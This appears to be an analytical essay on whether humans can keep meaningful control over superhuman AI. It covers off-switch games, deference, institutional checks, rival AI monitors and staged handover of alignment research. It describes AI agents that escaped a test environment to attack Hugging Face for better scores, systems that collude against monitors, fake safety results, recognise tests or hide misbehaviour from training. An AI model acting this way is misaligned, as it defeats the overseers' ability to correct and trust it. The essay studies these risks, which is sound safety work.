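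2. A system with a large enough lead already knows everything useful that people could tell it, including what they want.
3. It can get around any restriction that people place on it.
4. If it asks for their approval anyway, they depend on it to explain the choice, so they approve whatever it recommends.
5. Therefore nothing people contribute changes what the system does.

Step 2 is the information claim, step 3 the enforcement claim and step 4 the formality claim. Which claims matter depends on the system's goals. Only the enforcement claim matters for a hostile system, because such a system does not seek advice or permission. A system that aims to serve people does not have to be forced, so in that case the argument has to rely on the information and formality claims.

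The conclusion also depends on how control is defined. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people who cannot steer an AI system may still control what they care about, such as their food supply. They can also lose that control to a system much weaker than a superintelligence if it causes enough disruption.

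### Aguirre's case against control

Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that meaningful human control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. He considers control meaningful only if people can understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

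He gives three reasons. If the system's aims conflict with people's, people face an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. If its aims match theirs perfectly, differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought still make human control impossible or meaningless. Even if good methods of control existed, competition between developers and economic pressure to delegate would discourage people from using them.

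Aguirre concludes that superintelligence would absorb power from its makers instead of giving it to them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025*, his findings correct the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 435* that such arguments were getting harder to rebut because some behaviour that Aguirre and others had long warned about was now appearing in real systems.

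Requiring all five conditions sets a high standard. People who could shut down a system but not understand it would fall short, even though their input would still make a large difference. Aguirre could therefore be right that meaningful control is unattainable even if human input still matters. He allows an exception for systems that developers build with extreme care, verify by formal proof and make more capable only gradually, though he thinks this would require reversing current practice almost completely. His exception implies that the outcome depends on how developers build a system as well as on how capable it is.

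### Does human judgement still add information?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the information claim with a simple game. A system is considering an action whose value to a person is $U$. It wants to do what is best for the person but is unsure what $U$ is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it or switch the system off. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

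$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows an action of value $U$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over what the system believes.

If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the system is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. When the person reaches for the switch, the system learns that the action would have been harmful. The person only has to know what they want, not be cleverer than the system. The advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the system becomes certain. If the system is certain and the person sometimes errs, it does better not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

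Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10. The system gives "good" a probability of $p$, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. The expected values are

$$\text{acting} = 10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p - 1)$$

$$\text{waiting} = 10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p - e)$$

If the system estimates that the action is more likely good than bad, waiting is better when $e$ is less than $1 - p$, meaning that the person errs less often than the system would by simply acting. If the system puts the chance that the action is good at 60%, it should defer to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. At 99%, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. By this rule, a system that learns people's preferences well enough should defer to almost nobody.

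But the system may be wrong about how well it knows them. Suppose it is 99% sure an action is good when only 60% of such actions are, and the person errs 10% of the time.

| | Acting at once | Waiting for the person |
|---|---|---|
| What the system expects | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| What people get on average | 2 | 5 |

The system acts, and people end up 3 worse off on average than if it had waited. Their judgement was valuable, but the system had no reason to think so. The information claim therefore holds only if the system is right about what people want, and great ability at mathematics or strategy does not guarantee that.

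The 1% threshold also assumes that a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time, but a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 1,000. Acting at once is then worth −0.1 on average, because the rare disasters outweigh the successes. Waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.9. Even if that person caught only one bad action in five, waiting would still be worth 0.9. So a system that is wrong far less often than people may still have good reason to consult them about decisions that could end in disaster, provided people can recognise at least some of the disasters in advance.

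*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves a more general form of the game, which allows any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and shows that the system's choice depends on just five statistics. The paper describes the original assumptions about beliefs and mistakes as typically unrealistic.

### Obedience and fully updated deference

A robot that always obeys people also carries out their mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about what a person wants. If the second robot has an accurate model of the person, it never does worse on average than the first, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. For example, if someone who has ordered black coffee every morning for a year orders tea by mistake, the second robot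 may still bring coffee.

As the robot learns from people's orders, it ends up following only those it would have chosen anyway. Any single new order then has little effect, although the earlier ones taught the robot what to do. More irrational people eventually gain more from the robot's independence, but the robot takes longer to learn from them.

These results can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something people care about. Suppose a delivery robot compares three routes only by speed and cost. One is best on both, one is worst on both, and one is in between. Its owner orders it to take the middle route, which avoids a school. No weighting of speed and cost makes that route best, so the robot concludes that the order is a mistake and ignores it. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks a relevant feature is less obedient than it should be and can do worse than one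 that always obeys. If the model contains unnecessary features, the robot is more obedient and still does better than one that always obeys.

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple. They also found that a robot using one common method of estimating preferences should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if it is inclined to refuse, its model is probably missing something. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

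Researchers at MIRI raised a more general objection, known as fully updated deference, to the idea that uncertainty will keep AI systems open to correction. A system that defers because people know something it does not has a reason to defer only until it learns that thing. It can learn by watching people and asking them questions, without letting anyone switch it off. Once it has learned all it can, it will stop deferring, even if its answer is wrong.

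Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The system is uncertain only about which colour that is, so it would accept correction about the colour but still make the paperclips.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that people no longer need a system to defer once it has correctly learned what they want. They add that a system that starts out giving some probability to every possibility could learn that people do not want paperclips. Critics doubt that anyone can specify a learning process that reaches the right answer even with unlimited evidence, and they want corrigible systems because that process might go wrong. The critics seem right on this point, because although uncertainty makes a system listen while it is still learning, it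 does not protect people from a mistake the system cannot recognise.

### Does Ashby's law rule out control?

Some people base the enforcement claim on the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and living things. Suppose a regulator faces $D$ possible disturbances and has $R$ possible responses, and that no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. The number of different outcomes $O$ is then at least

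$$O \ge \frac{D}{R}$$

With 1,000 disturbances and 50 responses, the regulator cannot keep the number of outcomes below 20. If only one outcome is acceptable, it needs 1,000 responses. A superintelligence could presumably find more ways to cause trouble than people have ways to respond, so the law seems to imply that people would lose control.

Chin and colleagues list requisite variety as one of four requirements for control. The others are the ability to set and change goals, a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and parts whose goals do not conflict. They count time and reach as part of variety, so someone who has the right response but cannot use it quickly enough lacks the variety that control requires.

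However, the law's assumption often fails. A working off switch stops the system whatever it is doing, so people do not need a separate response for each thing it might do. To avoid being stopped, a hostile system would have to disable the switch or escape its reach. People can also reduce the number of disturbances in advance, for example by not connecting the system to the internet. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" to cover both measures taken beforehand and those taken in real time. A lead in speed affects measures taken beforehand much less.

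People can also use machines to increase the number of responses they can make, and Ashby himself discussed amplifying a regulator's abilities in this way. But they then have to trust the machines, so the difficulty remains. Ashby's law does limit people who try to answer a hostile system's moves one at a time. It does not show that they must match the intelligence of whatever they control, and it implies little about a system that is not trying to cause trouble.

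### Can people shut down a system that resists?

The enforcement claim requires the system to have both the power to resist and a reason to do so. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an economy without property rights, in which the strong take what they want from the weak. An owner who switches on an AI system loses everything only if, among other conditions, the system becomes stronger than the owner and wants more resources than everyone at or below the owner's strength has. A stronger system that wanted less would leave the owner with something. The paper also finds that, under various conditions, a system has reason to gain power to obtain resources and protect itself.

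Events in July 2026 make the possibility harder to dismiss. Hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI test escaped their isolated environment and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to get better test scores. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences he sees are that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

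Christiano argues that shutting down superhuman AI systems would be harder than it sounds. He thinks there could soon be billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything, with advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. This estimate is his own judgement, but it is striking because he had long argued that people can supervise more capable systems.

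An AI system that gains power does not necessarily take it from people. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines power as whatever, like money, helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. He argues that further work is needed to show that empowering AI systems is likely to radically disempower people. For example, a company run by an AI system could become rich while making its customers richer. Taking over would require another step, which people might prevent using institutions or other AI systems.

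### Can institutions control more capable agents?

People already direct others who know far more than they do, as when patients hire surgeons or shareholders hire managers. In economics, the person who delegates is the principal and the one who does the work is the agent. If an agent earns more than it could elsewhere because the principal cannot monitor it perfectly, the excess is called an agency rent.

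Christiano described a future in which automated companies and police systems eventually stop serving people, perhaps in many places at once, so that people could not recover. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this fear does not fit what economists have learned about agency failures.

Institutions depend on someone noticing when an agent cheats. Suppose cheating would earn an agent 10 and its principal can punish it only by ending a contract. If the principal catches half of all cheating, the contract has to be worth at least 20 more to the agent than its next best option. If the principal catches 5%, the contract has to be worth 200 more, and if it catches one case in 1,000, 10,000 more. A growing capability lead makes cheating harder to detect, so the contract has to be worth more to keep the agent honest. An agent that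 could cheat and then seize whatever the contract offered would have no reason to keep to it.

*And the AI would have got away with it too, if* makes the same criticism of Hanson more directly. Fraudulent investors betray their clients when they can get away with it, and in his reply Hanson assumes the point in dispute, that institutions or rivals would prevent powerful AI systems from getting away with it.

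Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined whether the economic research could answer this question. They found that its models rarely include agents more intelligent than their principals, and that small changes to a model's assumptions can change its results. Agency rents also measure only part of what might go wrong. They concluded that the findings do not transfer easily to AI, although someone could build new models of the same kind.

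Researchers have kept trying to apply principal-agent theory to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to AI agents that deceive the people or agents they work for, and argues that economists had already defined several of the problems that AI researchers have recently named. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI system's instructions to a contract that doesn't cover every situation, such as a crop of peas turning out to be rotten. Courts and shared customs help fill such gaps in human contracts, but only because the parties cannot easily ignore either.

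The argument that institutions can control a more capable party works well when the lead is moderate. A surgeon knows more than a patient but is still subject to the courts, and other surgeons can judge the operation. Such checks do not work on a system that is also more capable than the courts, auditors and police combined, unless those institutions have AI systems of their own.

### Can rival AI systems keep one another in check?

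The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people use many separate AI systems instead of relying on a single one. If a system is too capable for people to catch, its rivals could still catch it. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann discuss decentralised ways to reduce such risks and quote James Madison's argument that a government run by people must be able to control the governed and also be made to control itself.

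The psychologist Craig Kaplan puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10%, and believes that networks of superintelligent systems could bring it below 0.01% because the systems could check each other's work faster than people can think. Liron Shapira asked him in a debate, *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, why the systems would not just cooperate.

How reliably AI systems can monitor one another depends heavily on whether they share blind spots or collude. Suppose that five systems watch a sixth, and each has a 50% chance of catching a harmful plan. If their chances are independent, at least one catches it about 97% of the time. If they all have the same blind spots, the chance falls to 50%, and if all five join the plan, it falls to zero. Language models make increasingly similar mistakes as they become more accurate, so 97% is too optimistic for systems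 with similar training.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face show that AI systems can coordinate without being told to. But they came from one company and were working toward the same result. Coordination between systems from different companies that were rewarded for exposing one another would be much more worrying.

Barak, a computer scientist, suggests keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned system becomes capable enough to endanger the world. Zvi objects in *Being Against Handoverism* that even this would require limiting the speed of AI progress, and that Barak does not know how to do that.

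If rival AI systems do keep each other in check, people still have to choose the systems, set the rules they compete under and act on the results. That role might be enough for control, even though it does not require people to detect anything themselves. Their control would depend on at least one capable system continuing to give them truthful information.

### Must people match the intelligence of what they control?

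The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", dispute the idea that superior intelligence would bring a loss of control. A speed limiter can cap a car's speed however well the owner drives, and a bank can require two signatures for a large payment even if the person requesting it understands finance better than either signatory. Such measures limit what someone can do, so they do not depend on outwitting that person.

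A discussion on the newsletter Understanding AI includes a similar view, that AI will make more and more tactical decisions, as Waymo's self-driving cars already do from second to second, while generals continue to decide where to fight and what to attack. A reader replied that this implicitly assumes a limit to how intelligent AI can become. The reader is right that AI might eventually plan wars better than generals. Yet people often keep authority over advisers who are better at the work than they are, and even a better plan still has to be carried out.

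A more serious problem is that organisations may give up the limits voluntarily. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker expects that AI-run companies could operate much faster than human-run ones, and that the same might apply to armies and governments. A general who insists on approving every target could lose to one who does not. This supports Aguirre's point about competition, but it does not show that a capability lead makes control impossible, because giving up the limits is a choice that laws or treaties could change.

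Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* proposes regulating AI much as governments have regulated aviation and nuclear energy, with experts who monitor, test and approve the most powerful systems. The comparison works for accidents but is less useful for a system that recognises a test and changes its behaviour, which an aircraft cannot do. How well the proposal works therefore depends on whether the limits hold against a system that is looking for ways around them. A physical limit on the system's access to computers may hold, but a rule that it could persuade someone to waive probably would not.

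### Would approval become a formality?

Aguirre's analogy of the slow chief executive illustrates how people could lose control of a system that is trying to serve them. A human executive lives at one fiftieth of the speed of her rapidly growing company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten 40-hour working weeks. A one-hour meeting with her holds up her staff for 50 hours. In Clark's retelling, the staff mean well but cannot wait for her, so they route decisions around her and gradually take over running the company.

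The main difficulty is speed, not the amount of work. The head of a firm with 10,000 employees sees only a tiny part of what they do, but she can usually respond to important decisions in time because her employees think as fast as she does. The slow executive cannot do this for decisions that take a day or a week, but she could still influence longer ones. A project that takes the company ten years lasts 73 days for her, long enough to ask questions and change its direction.

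She would also need to understand the answers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recognises that people might have only nominal control, and proposes that AI systems should have duties like those of professional advisers. They would have to be loyal, be open about their actions, and obtain informed consent for important decisions. AI forecasts would help people foresee the results. These measures would help if the systems were honest. But if the same system makes a proposal, explains it and forecasts its effects, people have little independent basis for refusing. A second system with different training could give them one.

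*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues from history that formal checks may not survive a large strategic advantage, because a smarter and better organised newcomer usually remakes its surroundings to suit itself, and the original inhabitants cannot undo the changes. This argument is mostly about whether the checks can be enforced. In the slow executive's company, nobody attacks the checks, but her signature may stay on every document long after it has stopped affecting any decision.

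Another reply to the irrelevance argument is that people are the source of the goals. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI* proposes that people "supply the volition" while AI systems, perhaps without goals of their own, supply the ability. People's wishes cannot become obsolete in the way a grandmaster's advice can. A chess engine would play the same moves whatever the grandmaster thought, but a system that serves people should behave differently if they want something different.

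This is a good reply to the information claim, but it supports a role for people's wishes more clearly than a role for their decisions. If someone's partner always orders the right dish for them, their tastes still determine the meal, even though they don't need to speak to the waiter. But the members of a society form many of their wishes by arguing and voting, and a system that predicted the result would be replacing that process.

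Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes a related argument in a statement that Zvi quotes in full. Supporters of autocracy have long claimed that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei answers that even if this were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he says the same of government by AI. This is a reason for people to keep the final decision even when doing so does not improve the result, but whether they could keep it if a system refused to let them is a separate question.

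People's goals may also give too little guidance about choices they have never imagined. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how ants could have aligned people with the ants' interests. He expects a superintelligence to have options that people could not have imagined and that fit human concepts awkwardly at best. Ants might have asked for food and dry nests. People who honoured those requests would still have had to decide for themselves whether to breed larger ants, move a colony to another continent or connect every nest into one.

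## Can people hand over step by step before the lead is too large?

People might never have to control an AI system far more capable than they are. They could make one system safe while it is only slightly more capable, and that system could help make the next one safe. This could work if the first system is trustworthy on work that people cannot check, and if later systems correct the errors they inherit instead of passing them on. Nobody has shown that either condition holds, and people may have little time to find out.

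### One small step at a time

In the 2013 discussion of Wei Dai's post, Christiano concluded that only the case of a very slightly smarter system matters. He also explained that a single failure might not be catastrophic, because if system Z goes wrong, system Y, which is nearly as capable, can inspect Z's answers for attacks and help contain it. This fails if Y has behaved well only because it was too weak to misbehave, since Y might then join Z.

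Wei Dai expected the cautious approach to take a lot of work. If a system invents an improvement to itself, a careful overseer will want an explanation they can follow. Producing and studying that explanation could take more work than inventing the improvement, while a careless rival would approve the change without one.

Some optimists think the process could continue without limit, because each controllable generation can help control the next. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* replies that even if subhuman systems can oversee each other, this is weak evidence about superhuman ones. It also argues that any system able to do the hardest alignment research quickly would itself be dangerous, so people would have to solve the main problem before getting help with it. A commenter suggested a narrow program that proves theorems useful for alignment. Such a program could probably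 help safely, but proofs are already the easiest work to check.

### What must be true before handover?

In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer wrote about how developers might safely "pass the buck" to AI, which he defines as the point when AI agents do most of a company's software research and human oversight has little effect on safety. He imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day. That is 5,000 eight-hour workdays, so 50 people working full time could redo only 1% of each day's work. Someone might still have to press a button to approve each new system, but they would not know if the agents had faked the safety results.

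Clymer thinks that handing over is safer than keeping people in charge if the agents are better than the people they replace at everything the task requires, and remain at least as trustworthy until the task is finished. Developers could test the agents' ability by removing a year of safety research from their training data and asking them to rediscover it. Trustworthiness is harder to test. Clymer mainly argues that agents would be unlikely to change suddenly at handover unless they had been faking good behaviour, and that well-behaved agents would try to stay that way, for example by checking each other for signs of change.

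The agents could build a slightly more capable successor and leave the next step to it, so they would not have to make superintelligence safe themselves. Alternatively, they could start by advising developers on whether to trust them with more. Clymer also suggests rewarding agents for reporting each other's misbehaviour, but agrees that relying on them to police one another would be fragile.

In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith proposes a goal to reach before safe superintelligence. He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the less capable system.

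People could keep supervising the research as they worked toward this goal, intervening only when they found a problem. Carlsmith reserves the term "hand-off" for the point when people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. He would automate empirical research first, since people can judge it fairly well, and use the results to improve methods for judging conceptual research. Even then, developers might have too little time or devote too little computing power to safety. Research at the level of human experts might also be insufficient, however much of it they did.

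In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt considers handing over almost everything, including the development of new systems, strategic decisions and protection against rival AI projects. He thinks the systems would need several qualities first:

- They are not scheming.
- They have good judgement even on questions where they get little or no feedback.
- They do their best on work that nobody can check.
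- They remain corrigible, and keep all these qualities through the equivalent of decades of human work.

Greenblatt would hand over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. Those systems could then decide whether to build more capable ones. He thinks a rushed handover would be extremely risky but may be the best option left if developers cannot get more time.

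### What would people still decide?

Greenblatt wants people to keep making long-term decisions about values, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the resources of space. AI systems would deal with immediate dangers, keep people's options open, and accept correction from a group of people or a human-run institution. People might also make the strategic decisions at first, if the systems were trustworthy in other ways but poor at strategy. Clymer, by contrast, hopes to make human safety researchers like himself unnecessary, and leaves the longer-term future to AI systems.

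People would have more influence by keeping decisions about values than by approving each technical change, since decisions about values do not have to keep up with the pace of research. But people would still depend on AI systems to describe the options honestly.

### Can people train judgement that they lack?

Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who cannot tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could train an AI system that can. He gave the example of Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, trying in 2020 to train a system to say honestly whether the funder's forecast of human-level AI in 2050 was groundless. Suppose the funder held an essay contest to find its own mistakes, and its judges always gave the prize to someone who said AI was even less dangerous than the funder believed. A system trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them. Yudkowsky thought his own institute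 would face the same problem.

Clymer agreed that this kind of training would fail. He suggested training systems to imitate how reasonable people change their minds as they learn more. In his example, AI simulations of a researcher working for three months create and check a simulation of that researcher working for six months. The six-month version does the same for a one-year version, and so on. Twelve doublings would produce a simulation of about 1,000 years of work, but each version would only have to handle a small change from the one before.

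One critic replied that several researchers working for three months cannot always do what one could do in six, because some work has to happen in sequence. A combination of safe systems is also not necessarily safe. Another critic asked what developers would do if they found a simulated researcher planning to misbehave, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide the plan. Clymer said developers could use a second detection method to check whether the training had worked. This critic thought they would usually be unable to tell whether they had removed the behaviour or only the signs of it.

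Clymer conceded that his example was probably an inefficient way to make AI more capable. He expects developers to train systems mostly on tasks with checkable answers and then adjust them for harder ones. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to that adjustment if it relies on human judgement of questions that people judge badly. But the objection does not rule out that good judgement learned on easier tasks will carry over to harder ones.

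Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then designs better ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent may learn to predict something other than honesty. Researchers can partly check for this by giving agents questions that scientists settled after the agents' training cutoff. Success would show that the agents can sometimes reach correct conclusions before people do, but it would be weaker evidence about questions that people may never be able to settle.

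### Do errors build up or get corrected?

A long chain of handovers can be risky even if each step is quite safe, because every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent, a 99% chance of success at each step gives an 82% chance that all of twenty steps succeed. A 95% chance at each step gives only 36%. A 95% chance overall would require a chance of about 99.7% at each step.

Gradual damage can also accumulate without anyone noticing. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that if compliance with safety rules fell by 1% per generation, the loss after 50 generations would be about 40%. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which models repeatedly trained on their own output, starting from safe answers, became misaligned over successive rounds. The experiments covered only two families of models,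 with up to 32 billion parameters, and tested a much simpler process than one in which a capable system actively tries to make its successor safe.

Greenblatt hopes that capable systems will do the opposite and improve safety with each generation. He calls this possibility the "Basin of Good Deference". A system in the basin is aligned and wise enough to make its successors more so. To see why this matters, suppose each generation adds one unit of misalignment and passes on a share $r$ of what it inherited:

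$$m_{n+1} = r\,m_n + 1$$

If each generation corrects half of what it inherits, $r$ is 0.5, and misalignment stays below 2 units in a chain that starts with none. If each generation corrects nothing, misalignment reaches 20 units after twenty generations, and if each makes the inherited problems 10% worse, it reaches about 57. Developers do not know $r$ for real systems, and it could change as systems become more capable. Redwood Research's account describes the basin as probably real but possibly very hard to reach.

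*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a formal model of how alignment might erode. Once AI systems no longer depend on people, alignment may put them at a disadvantage without helping them spread. The least aligned type then eventually dominates, and does so faster if there are more AI generations per human generation. In the model, people can prevent this by continuing to offer benefits that favour aligned systems.

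Correcting errors also takes time. Greenblatt measures the research needed to keep a system trustworthy as a percentage of the research needed to make it more capable, and calls this percentage a tax. If computing power is fixed, a month of progress takes two months with a 100% tax, and eleven months if safety takes ten times as much work as capability. He thinks systems with a good start and a small or moderate lead over other dangers, such as one month, would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks. If they thought 30 times faster than people, that month would give them about two and a half years of thinking time. These figures are Greenblatt's guesses, and no experiment has measured the tax for systems at that level.

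The tax may be high. Chen and colleagues warn that their automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because the experiments were fast and the tests were fixed. When neither is available, alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

### Why ten safety studies may be worth little more than one

The multiplication also works only if people know how reliable each step is. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, a system called Agent N works with people to estimate the chance that its successor, Agent N+1, is not scheming. In their example, Agent N writes ten papers, each with evidence that the successor is safe. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave, the successor may be much more dangerous than the papers suggest.

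Suppose one in five new systems would scheme, and each study misses a scheming system 30% of the time. Developers fix any scheming they detect. If the ten studies fail independently, all of them miss a scheming system only about six times in a million. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes them all miss a scheming system. The table compares the results over twenty generations.

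| What the studies share | Chance that one generation is safe | Chance that all twenty are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so their errors are independent | 99.9999% | 99.998% |
| One assumption in each generation, with a new one each time | 98% | 67% |
| The same assumption in every generation | 98% | 90% |

Errors shared within a generation make each step less reliable than it looks, and running a hundred studies instead of ten would not fix this. Errors shared between generations make the whole chain more likely to succeed than multiplying the 98% for each step would suggest, because the failures tend to happen together. But if the shared assumption is false, later generations are likely to repeat the mistake. The calculation also leaves out that a scheming system, once it has passed its safety checks, can help write the safety evidence for its successor.

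Bowkis and colleagues note that relationships between pieces of evidence can change suddenly. For example, if Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed it could not do so becomes unreliable at once. People could ask an agent to select a few important studies for them to check, but they would then have to trust its selection. The researchers suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Another agent could test these by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but the new studies could still contain a mistake that the original studies shared.

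### How long will AI stay near human level?

Handover is possible only while a system is capable enough to take over and people can still judge whether to trust it. If $c_{\min}$ is the lowest level of capability that makes handover possible and $c_{\max}$ is the highest level that people can judge reliably, the time available is

$$t = \frac{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}{\text{rate of capability growth}}$$

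There is no safe window if $c_{\min}$ is higher than $c_{\max}$. Greenblatt thinks this could happen if handover requires systems that learn as efficiently from limited data as the best human experts. Such systems could also train on far more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime, so they might quickly become vastly superhuman. He thinks handover probably doesn't require such efficient learning, but he is unsure.

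MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Developers can also add computing power to a machine much more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. MIRI expects some dangerous problems to appear only in systems powerful enough that the first failure could be fatal, so people would have to solve them on the first critical try.

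Critics answer that Go is unusual. In chess, mathematics, writing and programming, AI needed years to progress beyond basic competence, and in some of these fields it had not yet surpassed the best people when the critics wrote in 2025. If systems near human level are available for several years, people can study them and use them to work on safety. One critic thought a three-year period of this kind would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

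Yudkowsky replied that a longer window does not remove the final test. He compared advanced AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However long people spend with the dragon while it is small, they must eventually rely on what they have learned when it is strong enough to destroy the city. If 24 things change between the safe and dangerous stages, and people observe 12 early and imagine another six, the remaining six could still surprise them.

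The critics accepted that there would be a first critical test, but not that people would probably fail it. A machine built in America usually works in Australia because the differences between the two places do not affect it, so they asked which differences between weaker and stronger AI systems would make a safety method fail. Their argument is strongest when the systems are not trying to deceive anyone. A scheming system might behave differently because it has become strong enough to win, and good results from earlier tests would then be poor evidence.

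Recent results fit neither view neatly. AI's rapid mastery of FrontierMath Tier 4 resembles MIRI's example of Go, but AI systems still do badly on many long and messy workplace tasks. Different abilities will therefore probably pass human level at different times. Handover requires good judgement on work that people cannot check, which seems to be among the slower abilities to develop. By the time AI systems have that judgement, they may far exceed people in other abilities that make them dangerous.

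AI's growing role in its own development could also shorten the time available for a gradual handover. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Since then, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AI is advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation. Both men lead companies with an interest in the subject, though Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads are consistent with their statements.

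Faster AI would shorten only some parts of a handover. If agents did ten years of human research in a year, they would do five years of work in six months, but the people deciding whether to trust the first agents would still have only six months. Greenblatt expects people to need at least a few months to prepare a safe handover. A window of only a few months would leave almost no room for mistakes and repeated tests, which a window of several years would allow.

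### How would people know that their input had stopped mattering?

People can keep approving AI systems' work after their approval has stopped making a difference. One way to check for this is to compare reviewers' verdicts with errors discovered later. Suppose reviewers doubt 100 of 1,000 pieces of work. If 30 of those 100 later turn out to contain errors, but only 45 of the other 900 do, the doubted work is six times as likely to be wrong. If the error rate is 5% in both groups, the verdicts no longer help tell good work from bad.

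Chan and colleagues propose that companies regularly look back at errors in this way, recording how serious they were, how long they took to find, and how much people and AI had reviewed the work. They acknowledge this would require more effort than their other measures of oversight. It can also reveal a problem only after errors have escaped, and it counts only errors that somebody eventually finds. In March 2026, they said there was little information about how often errors introduced by AI escape human review.

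A company can get an earlier warning by asking people to explain the work they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors choose important research and question the people responsible, who may not use AI during the meeting. At least one of them would have to understand each key part of the design and how it works in practice. They would not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what experts generally know. If they failed, development that depended on the work would stop until they fixed the problem, and repeated failures could suspend the team's authority to release new systems.

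The paper also collects signs that researchers' understanding is slipping. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, said he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said people now have to ask one copy of Astra to read another's output, although they were still reading the code themselves a generation or so earlier. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has increased while human review comments per line have fallen, and comments are particularly sparse for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. This does not necessarily mean that reviewers catch fewer errors, since better code may need fewer comments.

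The table lists signs that people are losing influence over AI research and what information is available about them.

| Sign | Why it matters | What is available now |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' verdicts stop predicting errors found later | Reviewers can no longer separate good work from bad. | Chan and colleagues have proposed a way to measure this, but there is little data. |
| People cannot explain work they approved | They are relying on the system's account of its own work. | Anthropic's and OpenAI's published measures do not test staff understanding. |
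| People intervene less often | Agents may need less help, or people may have stopped noticing mistakes. | OpenAI reports interventions by length of task. |
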